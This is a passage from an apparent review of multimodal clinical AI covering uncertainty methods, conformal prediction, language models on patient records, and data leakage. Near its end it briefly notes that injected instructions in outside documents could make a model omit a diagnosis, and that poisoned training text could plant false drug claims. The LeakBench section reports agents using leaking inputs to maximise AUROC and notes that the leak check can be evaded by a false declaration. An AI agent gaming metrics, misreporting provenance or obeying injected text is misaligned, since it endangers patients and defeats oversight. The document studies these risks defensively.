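belief in a diagnosis = its evidence / S

uncertainty = K / S

If the only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", 8 units of evidence for pneumonia and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. An unreadable X-ray should produce no evidence, which gives an uncertainty of 1. The method then combines the sources with a version of Dempster's rule, and the unreadable X-ray does not change the result from the other sources. The uncertainty is never zero, so no source can completely rule out a diagnosis, and Zadeh's extreme result cannot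 occur.

The method is still weak when sources contradict each other. Suppose the records provide 8 units of evidence for pneumonia and the X-ray provides 8 units against it. The combined beliefs are 0.44 each, which correctly leaves the question open, but the combined uncertainty is 0.11, lower than the 0.2 of either source alone. A hospital that used this number to decide which cases a doctor should review would give the contradictory case a lower priority than a case with a single clear source. The method also depends on the network producing little evidence when an image is bad. Palo and colleagues' model failed to solve the same problem for noisy ECGs, and their comparison did not include an evidential method.

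When a patient's record contains someone else's X-ray, the only sign may be that the image contradicts the other data. A reliability weight calculated from the image alone may stay high, because the image can be sharp and its finding clear. Comparing the predictions from each source before fusing them can reveal the mismatch. Developers can test this by swapping X-rays between patients with different illnesses and recording how often the system flags the conflict instead of returning an ordinary probability.

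## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is

Reliability weights and Dempster's rule deal with doubt about individual sources. A doctor also needs to know how much to trust the final prediction, which is usually a single number, such as a 20% risk of death.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose 40% of patients who arrive in intensive care after a cardiac arrest with the same age, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings die. A model with only these inputs can do no better than predict a 40% risk of death for each of them, even after training on a million such patients. Statisticians call the uncertainty that remains aleatoric. Training on more patients will not remove it, but adding a new source of data might reduce it. A recording of brain activity, for example, could distinguish patients who look identical in the other data.

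Suppose the training data include only three pregnant women. Pregnancy changes the normal range of many measurements, including heart rate and white cell count, so the model has little basis for predictions about pregnant patients. Records from several thousand more pregnant women would remove most of this uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic.

Good calibration does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients, of whom 980 resemble the training patients and 20 do not because they are pregnant. The outcome occurs in 194 of the first group and 8 of the second, or 202 of the 1,000. The model therefore looks almost perfectly calibrated, although 40% of the pregnant patients had the outcome.

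### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, each from different random starting weights or on a different sample of the patients. The models tend to agree about patients who resemble many in the training data and disagree about unusual ones. In this invented example, five models give two patients the same average risk.

| Patient | Five predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Part due to disagreement |
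|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 18%, 19%, 20%, 21%, 22% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar | 2%, 5%, 13%, 30%, 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the predicted probability is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50%. Entropy calculated from the average prediction is the same for two patients with the same average, even if the five separate predictions agree for one patient and disagree for the other. Subtracting the average entropy of the five predictions leaves the part that comes from disagreement, a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

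A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It starts with a prior for the weights and updates it with the data. The exact calculation is too hard for large networks, so developers usually approximate it, for example with a separate bell curve for each weight. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights and averages their outputs. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, switches off random parts of an ordinary network on each run and compares the results.

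These methods can all miss an error when every version of the model has learned the same false pattern from the same data, because the versions will all give the same wrong answer.

### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software always gives an answer and never indicates when that answer is uncertain. Selective prediction addresses this complaint. The system ranks cases by uncertainty, gives predictions for the more certain ones and refers the rest to a clinician.

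If a hospital makes 300 predictions a day and refers 20% of them to its clinicians, they have 60 cases to review, which takes five hours at five minutes each. This is worthwhile only if the clinicians judge these cases better than the model does, and cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too.

One score for selective prediction is the area under a curve that plots the error rate among retained cases against the share of cases retained. A smaller area is better. Another score is the selective AUROC, which averages the AUROC among retained patients over many referral rates. Neither score accounts for clinicians' time or mistakes.

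*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) uses the selective AUROC to test MedCertAIn, a Bayesian model that predicts death in hospital from data collected in the first 48 hours of intensive care. MedCertAIn is built on MedFuse, an existing intermediate fusion model. It combines measurements over time with chest X-rays from 6,215 stays in the MIMIC databases, all of which have both types of data.

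The new part is a set of 5,347 examples on which the model should be uncertain. Most are copies of training cases in which the measurements have been reversed in order or had noise added, and the X-rays have been blurred, cropped or flipped. The other 862 are real cases in which the X-ray and the measurements match poorly, according to a separate network. Training rewards accurate predictions on the ordinary cases and penalizes confident predictions on any of the 5,347 examples.

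| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.819 | 0.659 |
| Ensemble of MedFuse models | 0.819 | 0.657 |
| MedFuse with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| Bayesian MedFuse with a standard prior | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 |

Most of the improvement came from the damaged copies, which on their own gave a selective AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.749 for the poorly matched cases alone.

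It may seem odd that referring the least certain cases lowers the AUROC of the first four models. The reason is probably that entropy is highest near 50%. Death is fairly rare, so the predictions nearest 50% are mostly the highest ones, and referral removes many of the patients whom the model had correctly marked as high-risk. Take ten patients:

- **Died:** predicted risks of 60%, 55%, 40% and 5%
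- **Survived:** predicted risks of 45%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 4% and 2%

The AUROC is 0.79, because the patient who died has the higher prediction in 19 of the 24 possible pairings of a patient who died with one who survived. Referring the five patients with predictions closest to 50% to a clinician leaves one patient who died, with a prediction of 5%, and four who survived, with predictions of 20%, 10%, 4% and 2%. The AUROC for the remaining patients falls to 0.50, but the referral was useful because it sent three of the four dying patients to a clinician.

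Selective AUROC is weak evidence of whether referral would work. Lechuga López and colleagues averaged over referral rates from 0% to 99%, which gives the result at 99%, when only about 12 of the 1,242 test patients remain, as much weight as the result for all of them. DrFuse, a model with a different fusion design and no added uncertainty method, reached a selective AUROC of 0.785. That is almost two thirds of the way from MedFuse's score to MedCertAIn's, although DrFuse had a much higher calibration error (8.9%, compared with 3.2% for MedFuse and 4.3% for MedCertAIn). A hospital would learn more from the number of missed deaths at a referral rate it could manage.

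More elaborate measures of uncertainty do not always rank cases better. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined six warning signs, including missing information and disagreement between models, to predict errors in the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. Among cases for which their method returned a single diagnosis, the area under the error curve (lower is better) was 0.0096 with the combined score and 0.0084 with a simple measure of confidence. The combined score did estimate the probability of an error better, so it could still help where a hospital needs that probability.

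### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and the set contains the right diagnosis at a chosen rate. It works with any model that gives probabilities:

1. Set aside n patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training.
2. Score each of them as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
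3. Choose an acceptable error rate a, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and a = 0.1, this is the 90th score.
4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast cancer patient for whom the threshold was 0.860, so the conformal set included every subtype with a probability of at least 14%. The model gave 36.8% to HER2-low, a subtype with low levels of the protein HER2, and 36.4% to the correct subtype, HER2-negative. The single best answer would have wrongly suggested that the patient could receive a drug for HER2-low cancer. The conformal set contained both subtypes and "indeterminate", which suggested that more tests were needed.

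The set contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − a if the new patient and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. Random draws from one population meet this condition. With 99 earlier patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest earlier score. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets.

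Hu and colleagues tested the method on tissue images and gene activity from 3,747 breast cancer cases and 3,887 lung cancer cases. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the prediction sets would contain the correct answer. They used 1,000 cases of each cancer to set the thresholds.

| Task | Possible answers | Best single answer correct | Coverage | Average set size | Sets with one answer |
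|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: loss of heterozygosity, a type of genetic damage | 3 | 59.6% | 90.2% | 1.99 | 23.6% |
| Breast: subtype | 4 | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.00 | 31.0% |
| Lung: biopsy site | 3 | 45.6% | 93.1% | 2.55 | 1.4% |
| Lung: tumour site | 3 | 44.4% | 91.5% | 2.51 | 3.3% |

These figures are averages over single-source and fused models, and the choice between them affected the sets less than the task did. When the best single answer was wrong, the set still contained the right one in 73% to 87% of cases. The highest figure, for lung biopsy sites, partly reflects how large those sets were. They contained 2.55 of the three possible answers on average, so adding answers at random would have recovered about 78% of the errors. For breast cancer subtypes, the set recovered 73%, compared with about 33% at random.

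### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and 50 have a rare form. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 880 patients with the common form and 20 with the rare form, coverage is 90% overall but only 40% for the rare form.

In real data, prediction sets can come close to their coverage target overall and still miss most deaths. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of death from 106,488 intensive-care records in 82 hospitals. With XGBoost and separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, the sets included the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so sets that nearly always contained only "survives"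 could still come close to the 90% target. Multiplying every predicted odds of death by four raised coverage among patients who died to 59.3%. The AUROC did not change and overall coverage stayed near the target, so neither measure would reveal the problem.

Developers can set separate thresholds for each outcome or group, but this tends to make the prediction sets larger. When You et al. calibrated by both predicted risk and outcome, the sets included death for 90.8% of the patients who died. But for 63.7% of all patients, the sets included both death and survival, which doesn't help a doctor.

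Bi and colleagues found the same trade-off in 3,434 people with Parkinson's disease, a rarer group of mostly similar disorders, or neither. About three quarters of a typical person's data were missing. The best single answer was right 89.3% of the time but identified only 10.3% of the rarer group. Conformal sets with a separate threshold for each diagnosis included the right answer for 98.1% of that group and 93.4% of everyone, and averaged 1.85 diagnoses. A more cautious version, which combined the sets from 21 analyses, included the right answer for everyone in the rarer group. But it also listed the rarer diagnosis for 97.5% of all patients, so the listing did little to show who had it.

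Separate thresholds also need enough patients in each group. With eight patients and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every diagnosis. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the largest available score when forecasting ranges for Alzheimer's measurements. For people with two copies of the high-risk APOE4 gene variant, a shared threshold gave 87% coverage in one of the two cohorts, while a separate threshold gave 56%. Across both cohorts, standard conformal methods fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 comparisons. Pooling scores from several rounds of training and testing and setting a minimum width for the ranges raised coverage for the APOE4 group to 91%, but made the ranges about 45% wider than with the shared threshold.

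Moving the model to another hospital breaks exchangeability. Suppose that 10% of patients at the first hospital score above the threshold of 0.86. At the second hospital, older X-ray machines cause the model to give lower probabilities to the correct diagnoses, so 25% of patients score above 0.86. Coverage drops to 75%, but the software still reports 90%. Setting a new threshold with the second hospital's patients would restore the guarantee there.

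Combined results from several hospitals can hide such failures, because 84% coverage at one and 96% at another average out to 90%. In a study by You and colleagues, separate thresholds for patients with and without a measurement brought a logistic regression model 1.9 percentage points closer to the target across the pooled hospitals, but only about 0.5 points closer on average within individual hospitals.

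### Whether clinicians use the information

Even a correct estimate of uncertainty helps only if clinicians respond to it sensibly. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that they may ignore complicated or badly presented uncertainty information and treat each output as right or wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not settle how a person should best use a conformal set. For example, a set containing pneumonia and heart failure does not show which is more likely or which to treat first.

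Some experiments support these concerns. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer diagnosis. High confidence scores increased their trust in the AI, but they relied on it too much and their diagnoses became less accurate. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of predictions and uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which were misleading. This rate of agreement doesn't show whether the scores helped, because that would require a comparison with experts who did not see them.

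The favourable evidence mostly concerns trust and speed. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI-drawn outlines on spinal scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per scan fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They also rated the outlines slightly higher. Faster and more trusting reviews help only if the physicians still catch the errors, which none of these results measures.

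A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco directly examines diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians will assess patients with chest pain or breathlessness using AI predictions, with or without 95% intervals. Some predictions will be deliberately misleading, to test whether the intervals help clinicians recover from bad advice.

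## Language models that read patient records

Methods for estimating uncertainty mostly apply to models that choose from a fixed list of outcomes. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes its answer as free text, so it can be wrong in many more ways. Researchers mainly use these models with patient records to extract facts from notes into tables, summarize long histories, and reason over notes, values and images together. They can also propose standard codes for medical terms, build prediction models and generate possible future health histories.

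### Extracting facts from a note

Suppose a hospital wants a table of its stroke patients' medical histories. A program sends the model each note with a list of fields to fill in. The model returns a value for each field, or "not recorded" if the note has no answer. The program checks that the dates and numbers are plausible and stores them. Take an invented note from 12 March 2026:

> Woman, 71, weak left arm since this morning. Brief stroke-like attack about two years ago. Mother had diabetes. Takes apixaban for irregular heartbeat. Smoking not discussed.

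Four of the entries could go wrong as follows.

| Field | Text in the note | Wrong entry | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Smoking not discussed | Never smoked | Invented fact |
| Blood thinner | Takes apixaban | Not recorded | Omission |
| Date of earlier attack | About two years ago | March 2026 | Wrong date |
| Diabetes | Mother had diabetes | Yes | Relative's disease given to the patient |

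All four entries would pass a plausibility check, but they are not equally dangerous. Apixaban raises the risk of bleeding from the clot-dissolving drugs doctors use for strokes, so omitting it could lead to serious harm. The mother's diabetes would probably only raise a predicted risk. An error rate that counts every field equally does not show this difference.

Invented facts were the least common type of error in a study of emergency stroke records, *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*. Two clinicians reviewed 289 records. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for 45% of the error types they identified, complicated expressions of time for 28%, abbreviations for 18% and invented facts for 9%. The language model had trouble determining whether "hypertension diagnosed several years ago" was a current condition. The abbreviation "CA" could mean cancer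 or cardiac arrest, depending on context.

Language models can be highly accurate when they extract narrow fields. *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* used the language model Qwen-3 to extract four examination findings from notes written before surgery. A medical informatics engineer scored 500 random cases, and the average scores for the four findings ranged from 93.4% to 99.6%. An extraction with any false content scored zero, and an incomplete one got partial credit. The 93.4% could therefore mean that about 7% of the extractions contained something false, or that a larger share left something out.

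Small error rates also add up. If each field is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, only about 55% of records with 30 fields are completely correct.

The data used to check a model's answers can also be wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's extractions from radiation oncology notes matched the hospital's routine data 83.8% of the time, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong. If that share applies to the whole test set, the model's true accuracy could be as high as 91% (if it was right wherever the routine data was wrong) or as low as 76% (if it repeated every mistake).

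### Summaries and copied notes

Summaries are harder to score than tables because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Reviewers need to check for false statements by splitting the summary into individual claims and looking for each one in the record. They also need to check for omissions by listing the facts a doctor would need and looking for those in the summary. This second check takes more medical judgement because somebody has to decide what matters for the patient. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent text from generative models can omit critical alternatives, amplify false premises and sound more certain than it should.

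Copied notes make both checks harder. Doctors often start a note by copying the previous day's and editing it. Suppose a patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 2.4 mg/dL on Monday, and the doctor writes "acute kidney injury". By Thursday the value is back to a normal 0.9, but all four daily notes contain the phrase. A model that summarizes the record receives four mentions of kidney injury and one recent normal result. All four mentions come from Monday's observation, so counting them separately is the same mistake as counting an X-ray and its report as independent evidence.

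*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists text copied forward from earlier notes among the hazards of clinical notes. If the original statement was wrong, each copy makes it look better supported. A program can find passages that repeat earlier notes word for word and keep only the first, with its date. However, this can remove evidence of a later examination, because identical wording can also mean that a doctor checked the patient again and found no change.

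A language model has no built-in rule that a laboratory result takes priority over a sentence in a note. When developers convert the results to text, the model receives both as part of one long input. If a patient's kidney injury had resolved by Thursday, a good summary would explain that. To test which source the summary depends on, developers can change the creatinine result in one copy of the record and the doctor's sentence about the injury in another, then see which change alters the summary.

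Irrelevant text can also affect a model's answers. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judged whether a chest X-ray was normal when they were also given up to five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray. With five extra reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, but the accuracy of MedGemma 1.5, a smaller medical model, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The extra reports were artificial and plainly irrelevant. An outdated note about the same disease would probably mislead a model more.

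### Whether models use the images they receive

A correct answer about an X-ray does not prove that the model used the X-ray. *MedQA-MM* (2026) examined six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. Across 13 configurations of open models, accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The images therefore raised accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points. The options also contained clues in their wording, and accuracy dropped by 6.6 percentage points when the researchers removed telltale differences in length.

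Swapping the image is a more direct test than removing it, because a model may respond differently when it has no image at all. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then replaced the X-ray with another patient's without changing the question. A model that reads images well should change its answer if the correct answer is different for the new X-ray, and keep it otherwise. The table shows how often seven of the systems changed an answer that had been correct.

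| System | Accuracy with the original X-ray | Changed when the correct answer reversed | Changed when it stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier without a language model | 72.2% | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
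| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

The first four systems clearly used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap that made those answers wrong. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its changes had little to do with the finding it was asked about. The image classifier's accuracy is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present.

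The model that received no image was more accurate than two models that did. It scored 91.8% on one group of 452 questions because the finding was present in every case and the model nearly always answered "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the part of the image radiologists had marked than in correct answers that did not, so their confidence would not help a doctor identify which answers were based on the image.

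Larger commercial models can also rely heavily on text. Restrepo and colleagues took 1,000 cases, each with an X-ray and accompanying text, and replaced either the X-ray or the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They scored the models' answers against the original diagnosis.

| Model | Both original | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
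| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The answers followed the text almost completely. A model that is right 83% of the time from text and 67% from the image has some reason to rely on the text. The test also favours text, because the diagnoses came from labels based on radiologists' reports. However, a doctor who saw a normal X-ray with text describing a diseased chest would suspect a mix-up. The models could only answer "normal" or "abnormal", so the experiment does not show whether they would have pointed out the conflict if allowed to. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and a hospital would need to repeat the test on them.

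A model may answer consistently without relying much on the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured whether models change their answers when someone rewords the question. MedGemma-27B was fairly stable, but its answers without the image matched its answers with the image 84% to 89% of the time. Its stability may therefore come partly from relying on language instead of the image.

### Language models and conventional models on structured data

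Language models can also make forecasts like those that conventional models made in earlier sections. Developers turn the values in a patient's record into text, such as "Heart rate: 92 bpm", add the notes and train the model to predict the outcome. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, trained five language models this way. They compared these models with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, for predicting kidney transplant failure within 360 days, and with neural networks for predicting death in hospital. The table gives the AUROCs.

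| Task | Conventional, structured data | Language models, structured data | Conventional, with notes | Language models, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant failure | 0.89 | 0.86–0.88 | Not tested | 0.89–0.90 |
| Death in hospital | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91–0.93 |

Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that language models outperform the gradient boosting system that a German transplant centre is evaluating in a clinical study. But the language models did slightly worse when they had only structured data, and matched or slightly outperformed gradient boosting only when they also had notes that it lacked. A fairer test would give gradient boosting some information from the notes too. The data came from 1,516 patients and the results have no confidence intervals, so a difference of 0.01 means little. The language models' advantage in predicting death is more convincing, because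 the conventional model in that comparison also had the notes.

Liu and colleagues found a larger advantage for language models on structured data. They converted each patient's data to text, ran it through an unmodified language model and trained only a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers. The classifier assigned 89.3% of 2,047 test admissions to the correct one of seven diagnosis groups, compared with 81.6% for XGBoost. Predictions of certain closely related diagnoses also counted as correct in both figures. The language model may have had an advantage because its earlier training covered what the drugs are for, which XGBoost has to learn from the training patients.

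This task is easier than forecasting, however, because the data covered the entire hospital stay, including treatments that doctors chose based on the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues describe the task as help with coding at discharge. The two systems also received somewhat different inputs, since only XGBoost had vital signs.

Training on the task seems to matter. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a 2026 heart failure study by El Khettari and colleagues, in which a trained model that combined text and structured data predicted deaths better than language-model approaches. Moment, a general time-series model that is not a language model, also did badly without medical training. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it predicted deaths in hospital from vital signs and basic patient data with an AUROC of 0.734, while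 simple hourly averages reached 0.854. For a hospital with only structured data, gradient boosting is still a sensible first choice, and it needs far less computing power.

### Microsoft's test on simulated cases

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes how the system uses several AI agents that work together like a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

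*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a test that is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is. The system or physician starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper has the full case and answers each request. If the case does not include a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. When the system or physician commits to a diagnosis, another program compares it with the correct one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

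The test therefore leaves out much of what makes real records difficult. The gatekeeper answers every question, and always about the right patient, while a hospital record may have no answer, two conflicting answers or an answer copied from last week. The test also leaves out delays, such as waiting a day for a blood culture while the patient gets worse. People who write up a case for publication already know the diagnosis when they choose which details to include, so the text may contain fewer distractions than a real chart. Invented results may also fit the correct diagnosis better or worse than a real patient's results would.

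The comparison with physicians is also limited because they were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally refer a case this hard to specialists. The study did not measure whether patients would have received better treatment. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. That study would test the system on real patients, but not at a hospital new to the benchmark, which also includes MIMIC cases from Beth Israel.

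### Catching the errors

A common defence is to make the model cite the passage that supports each entry. In the stroke example, anyone who sees "Mother had diabetes" next to the entry "Diabetes: yes" will notice the mistake. Citations do not help with omissions, because an omitted drug has no entry to cite a passage for. They can also make a copied error look reliable, since the passage is in the record.

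Automatic checks can direct reviewers to the entries most likely to be wrong. The stroke study used two such checks. One measured similarity between pieces of text and flagged 93 records, of which 58 (62.4%) contained an error. The other flagged 14 records that needed a fallback step to search for relevant passages, of which 11 (78.6%) contained an error. Clinicians also reviewed 182 randomly chosen records that neither check had flagged and found errors in seven (3.8%).

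Even a 3.8% error rate adds up to many errors because most records had no flag. The 289 reviewed records were about a quarter of the total, which leaves roughly 1,060 unflagged records. At the same error rate, about 40 of them would contain an error, compared with 69 of the flagged ones. The checks therefore caught about 63% of the faulty records, and a hospital that reviewed only flagged records would miss the rest. Because this estimate rests on seven errors, the true figure could plausibly be between about 45% and 80%.

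Human review can work well alongside these tools. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each filled in data for ten patients by reading the charts and for ten others by correcting a model's entries, which came with source passages. The study reports that the second method saved time and improved accuracy. It compared the whole workflow with manual review, so it does not show how much the source passages helped or how many of the model's errors the clinicians missed. A hospital can measure missed errors by planting known errors in a sample of entries and counting how many the reviewers correct, with separate counts for omissions and for errors that could cause serious harm.

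Reviewers also need to consider that the record itself may be false. When Restrepo and colleagues swapped the text, an error that resembles filing a report under the wrong patient, 62% of GPT-5's correct answers and 66% of Gemini 3 Pro's became wrong. A document from outside the hospital could also contain hidden instructions to the model, such as to leave out a diagnosis.

False medical text in a language model's training data can affect many patients at once. A model that learns a false claim about one drug may repeat it whenever that drug comes up but answer other questions normally, so its average score on a general medical exam would barely change. Developers are more likely to find such an error by asking the model about individual drugs and comparing its answers with an approved reference.

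## Leaked information and traces of clinicians' decisions

A model can receive accurate data about the right patient and still look better in tests than it will be on the ward. One cause is data leakage, for example when the inputs for predicting sepsis include its billing code, which coders add only after discharge. The other cause is inputs that reflect what clinicians already suspect. Suppose a model predicts at 07:00 whether a patient is developing sepsis, and its inputs include a blood culture that a doctor ordered at 06:50. This isn't leakage, because the order was in the record before the prediction. But the doctor ordered the culture because she already suspected sepsis, so an alarm at 07:00 would tell her nothing new.

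Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that dependence on clinicians' judgement should be tested separately from leakage. A leakage check compares times, so it will not flag the blood culture.

### Inputs from the future

An input can look harmless and still leak information about the outcome. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, found such an input in their own earlier work. Their model predicted, 48 hours after patients entered intensive care, which of them would die in hospital. One of its inputs was the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. Longer stays were associated with more deaths, so this input leaked information about who would die. The team removed it and replaced all the earlier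 results. They also left out diagnosis codes, which have no time stamp in MIMIC-IV.

Developers increasingly leave the choice of inputs to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs its own code. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents would avoid leaks. They gave each agent artificial records resembling those of Chinese hospitals and told it to build a model that predicted death in hospital with the highest possible AUROC. The available inputs included length of stay, procedures and complications that arose after admission. The table shows how many of ten runs used at least one of these three.

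| Agent's language model | No prediction time given | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | 9 |

The two older models, in the bottom rows, often leaked even when told not to, although the full logs of those runs no longer exist. A single run with Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak under either instruction. Ten runs without a leak are also compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%.

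The first column partly reflects an incomplete instruction, since nobody told the agents when the model would run, though a careful statistician would have asked. The same fault occurs without a language model. A simple program that adds whichever input most improves the AUROC selected every leaking input in all ten of its runs, and it did the same when the goal was the AUPRC.

Leaks can be hard to detect from the AUROC. In MIMIC-IV, leaking inputs raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. On the artificial records, a model with leaks had an apparent AUPRC of 0.45, which fell to 0.27 when Bao and colleagues refitted the model without the leaks. In data from 12 Chinese hospitals, the AUPRC of an agent's model fell from 0.28 to 0.14.

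An invented example shows why the two measures differ so much. Of 10,000 patients, 200 die. A model rates 490 of the survivors as higher risk than all the patients who die, and the other 9,310 as lower risk. Its AUROC is 0.95, but catching every death would take 690 alarms, of which 29% would be correct. If a leaking input reduces the number of survivors rated too high from 490 to 49, the AUROC rises only to 0.995, while the share of correct alarms rises to 80%.

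LeakBench detects leaks by checking provenance, meaning where each input comes from. The check rejects any input that becomes available after the prediction time. An input calculated from several others counts as available only when the last of them is. If the agent does not state what it calculated an input from, the check rejects that input too. In an early trial, the check caught a Claude model that had included a leaking variable in a new count.

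A filter that looks for suspicious column names is much easier to defeat than the provenance check. It caught the leak in all ten runs at first, but in none after the researchers gave the columns innocent names, such as "severity index" for length of stay. The provenance check still caught all ten. Deleting the rejected inputs and refitting the model repaired it. However, the check relies on what the agent declares, so a false statement about an input's origin would get through. Independent clinicians have not yet confirmed the availability times that the check uses for real data.

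### The same patient in training and test data

Leakage can also come from how researchers split their data. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark they had run. It used 29,083 chest X-rays of 10,479 patients from the MIMIC databases, with 11 EHR variables such as age, heart rate and blood counts, to predict eight diagnoses. The team had originally split the data by X-ray, not by patient.

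In the first results, models that used only the EHR variables scored highest for every diagnosis, with an average F2 score of 0.737, compared with 0.283 for images alone. (F2 is like the F1 score but gives recall more weight.) But 77% of the test X-rays belonged to patients who also appeared in the development data, and each patient had the same EHR values and labels on every X-ray.

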